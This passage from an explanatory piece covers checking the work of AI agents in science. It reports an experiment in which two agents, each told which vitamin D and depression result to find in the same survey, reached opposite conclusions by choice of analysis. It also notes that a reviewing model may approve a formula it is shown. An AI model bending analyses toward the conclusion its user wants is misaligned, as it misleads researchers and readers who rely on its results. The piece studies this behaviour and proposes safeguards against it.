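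The wording of the request matters too. A second model that is asked whether $1 + 0.0667\,\theta_0^2$ looks reasonable may well answer yes, since the form is correct and the number is close. It is safer to ask the model to derive the coefficient from the force law, without showing it 0.0667, and then compare the two values. That way, the check doesn't rely on the model's opinion of the formula. Agreement can still be a shared mistake, as Schwartz found when three models missed the same terms.

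Even good automatic checks leave more work than people can do. Mo proposes running the checks on everything, having people inspect a random sample and whatever the checks flag, and saving full review for high-stakes claims. Random sampling can easily miss rare patches. If 5% of results contain one, a reviewer who examines 20 results has a 36% chance of seeing none.

### Results with no reference answer

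Much of biology has no reference code, exact limit or conservation law against which to check the quantity of interest. Fa and Culjak (2026) show how much freedom this leaves in the analysis in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods but could choose which people to include and which other factors to adjust for.

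Both agents reached the conclusion their user wanted. The first found that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.068 lower. In the same units, the second found a score 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. These results conflict less than the agents' conclusions do, because the first estimate lies inside the second interval. That estimate is small for a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and the second agent had chosen an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect of that size. The experiment still shows that an agent can reach the conclusion its user wants without breaking any rule of good practice.

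Fa and Culjak propose that anyone who presents such a finding should also present the best attempt to refute it. Agents have made analysis so fast that lack of time is no longer much of an excuse for not trying. One useful attempt is to run the whole analysis on data known to contain no real effect. A scientist can shuffle the depression scores among the people in the survey, which destroys any real link with vitamin D, and let the agent search again. If the agent tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" link in the shuffled data. A finding that the agent can reproduce that easily from noise deserves little weight. The scientist can also plant an artificial effect of known size to check whether the analysis would miss a real link.

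Neither test deals with confounding. People who exercise outdoors get more vitamin D from sunlight and may also be less depressed because they exercise. The resulting correlation is real, so shuffling the scores removes it, just as it would if vitamin D were the cause. Further analysis of the survey can adjust only for factors it measured. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give vitamin D to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the halves. Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis until such an experiment has tested it. They expect the gap to close as agents gain control of automated laboratories, but a trial on depression would still take months, however quickly an agent could design it.
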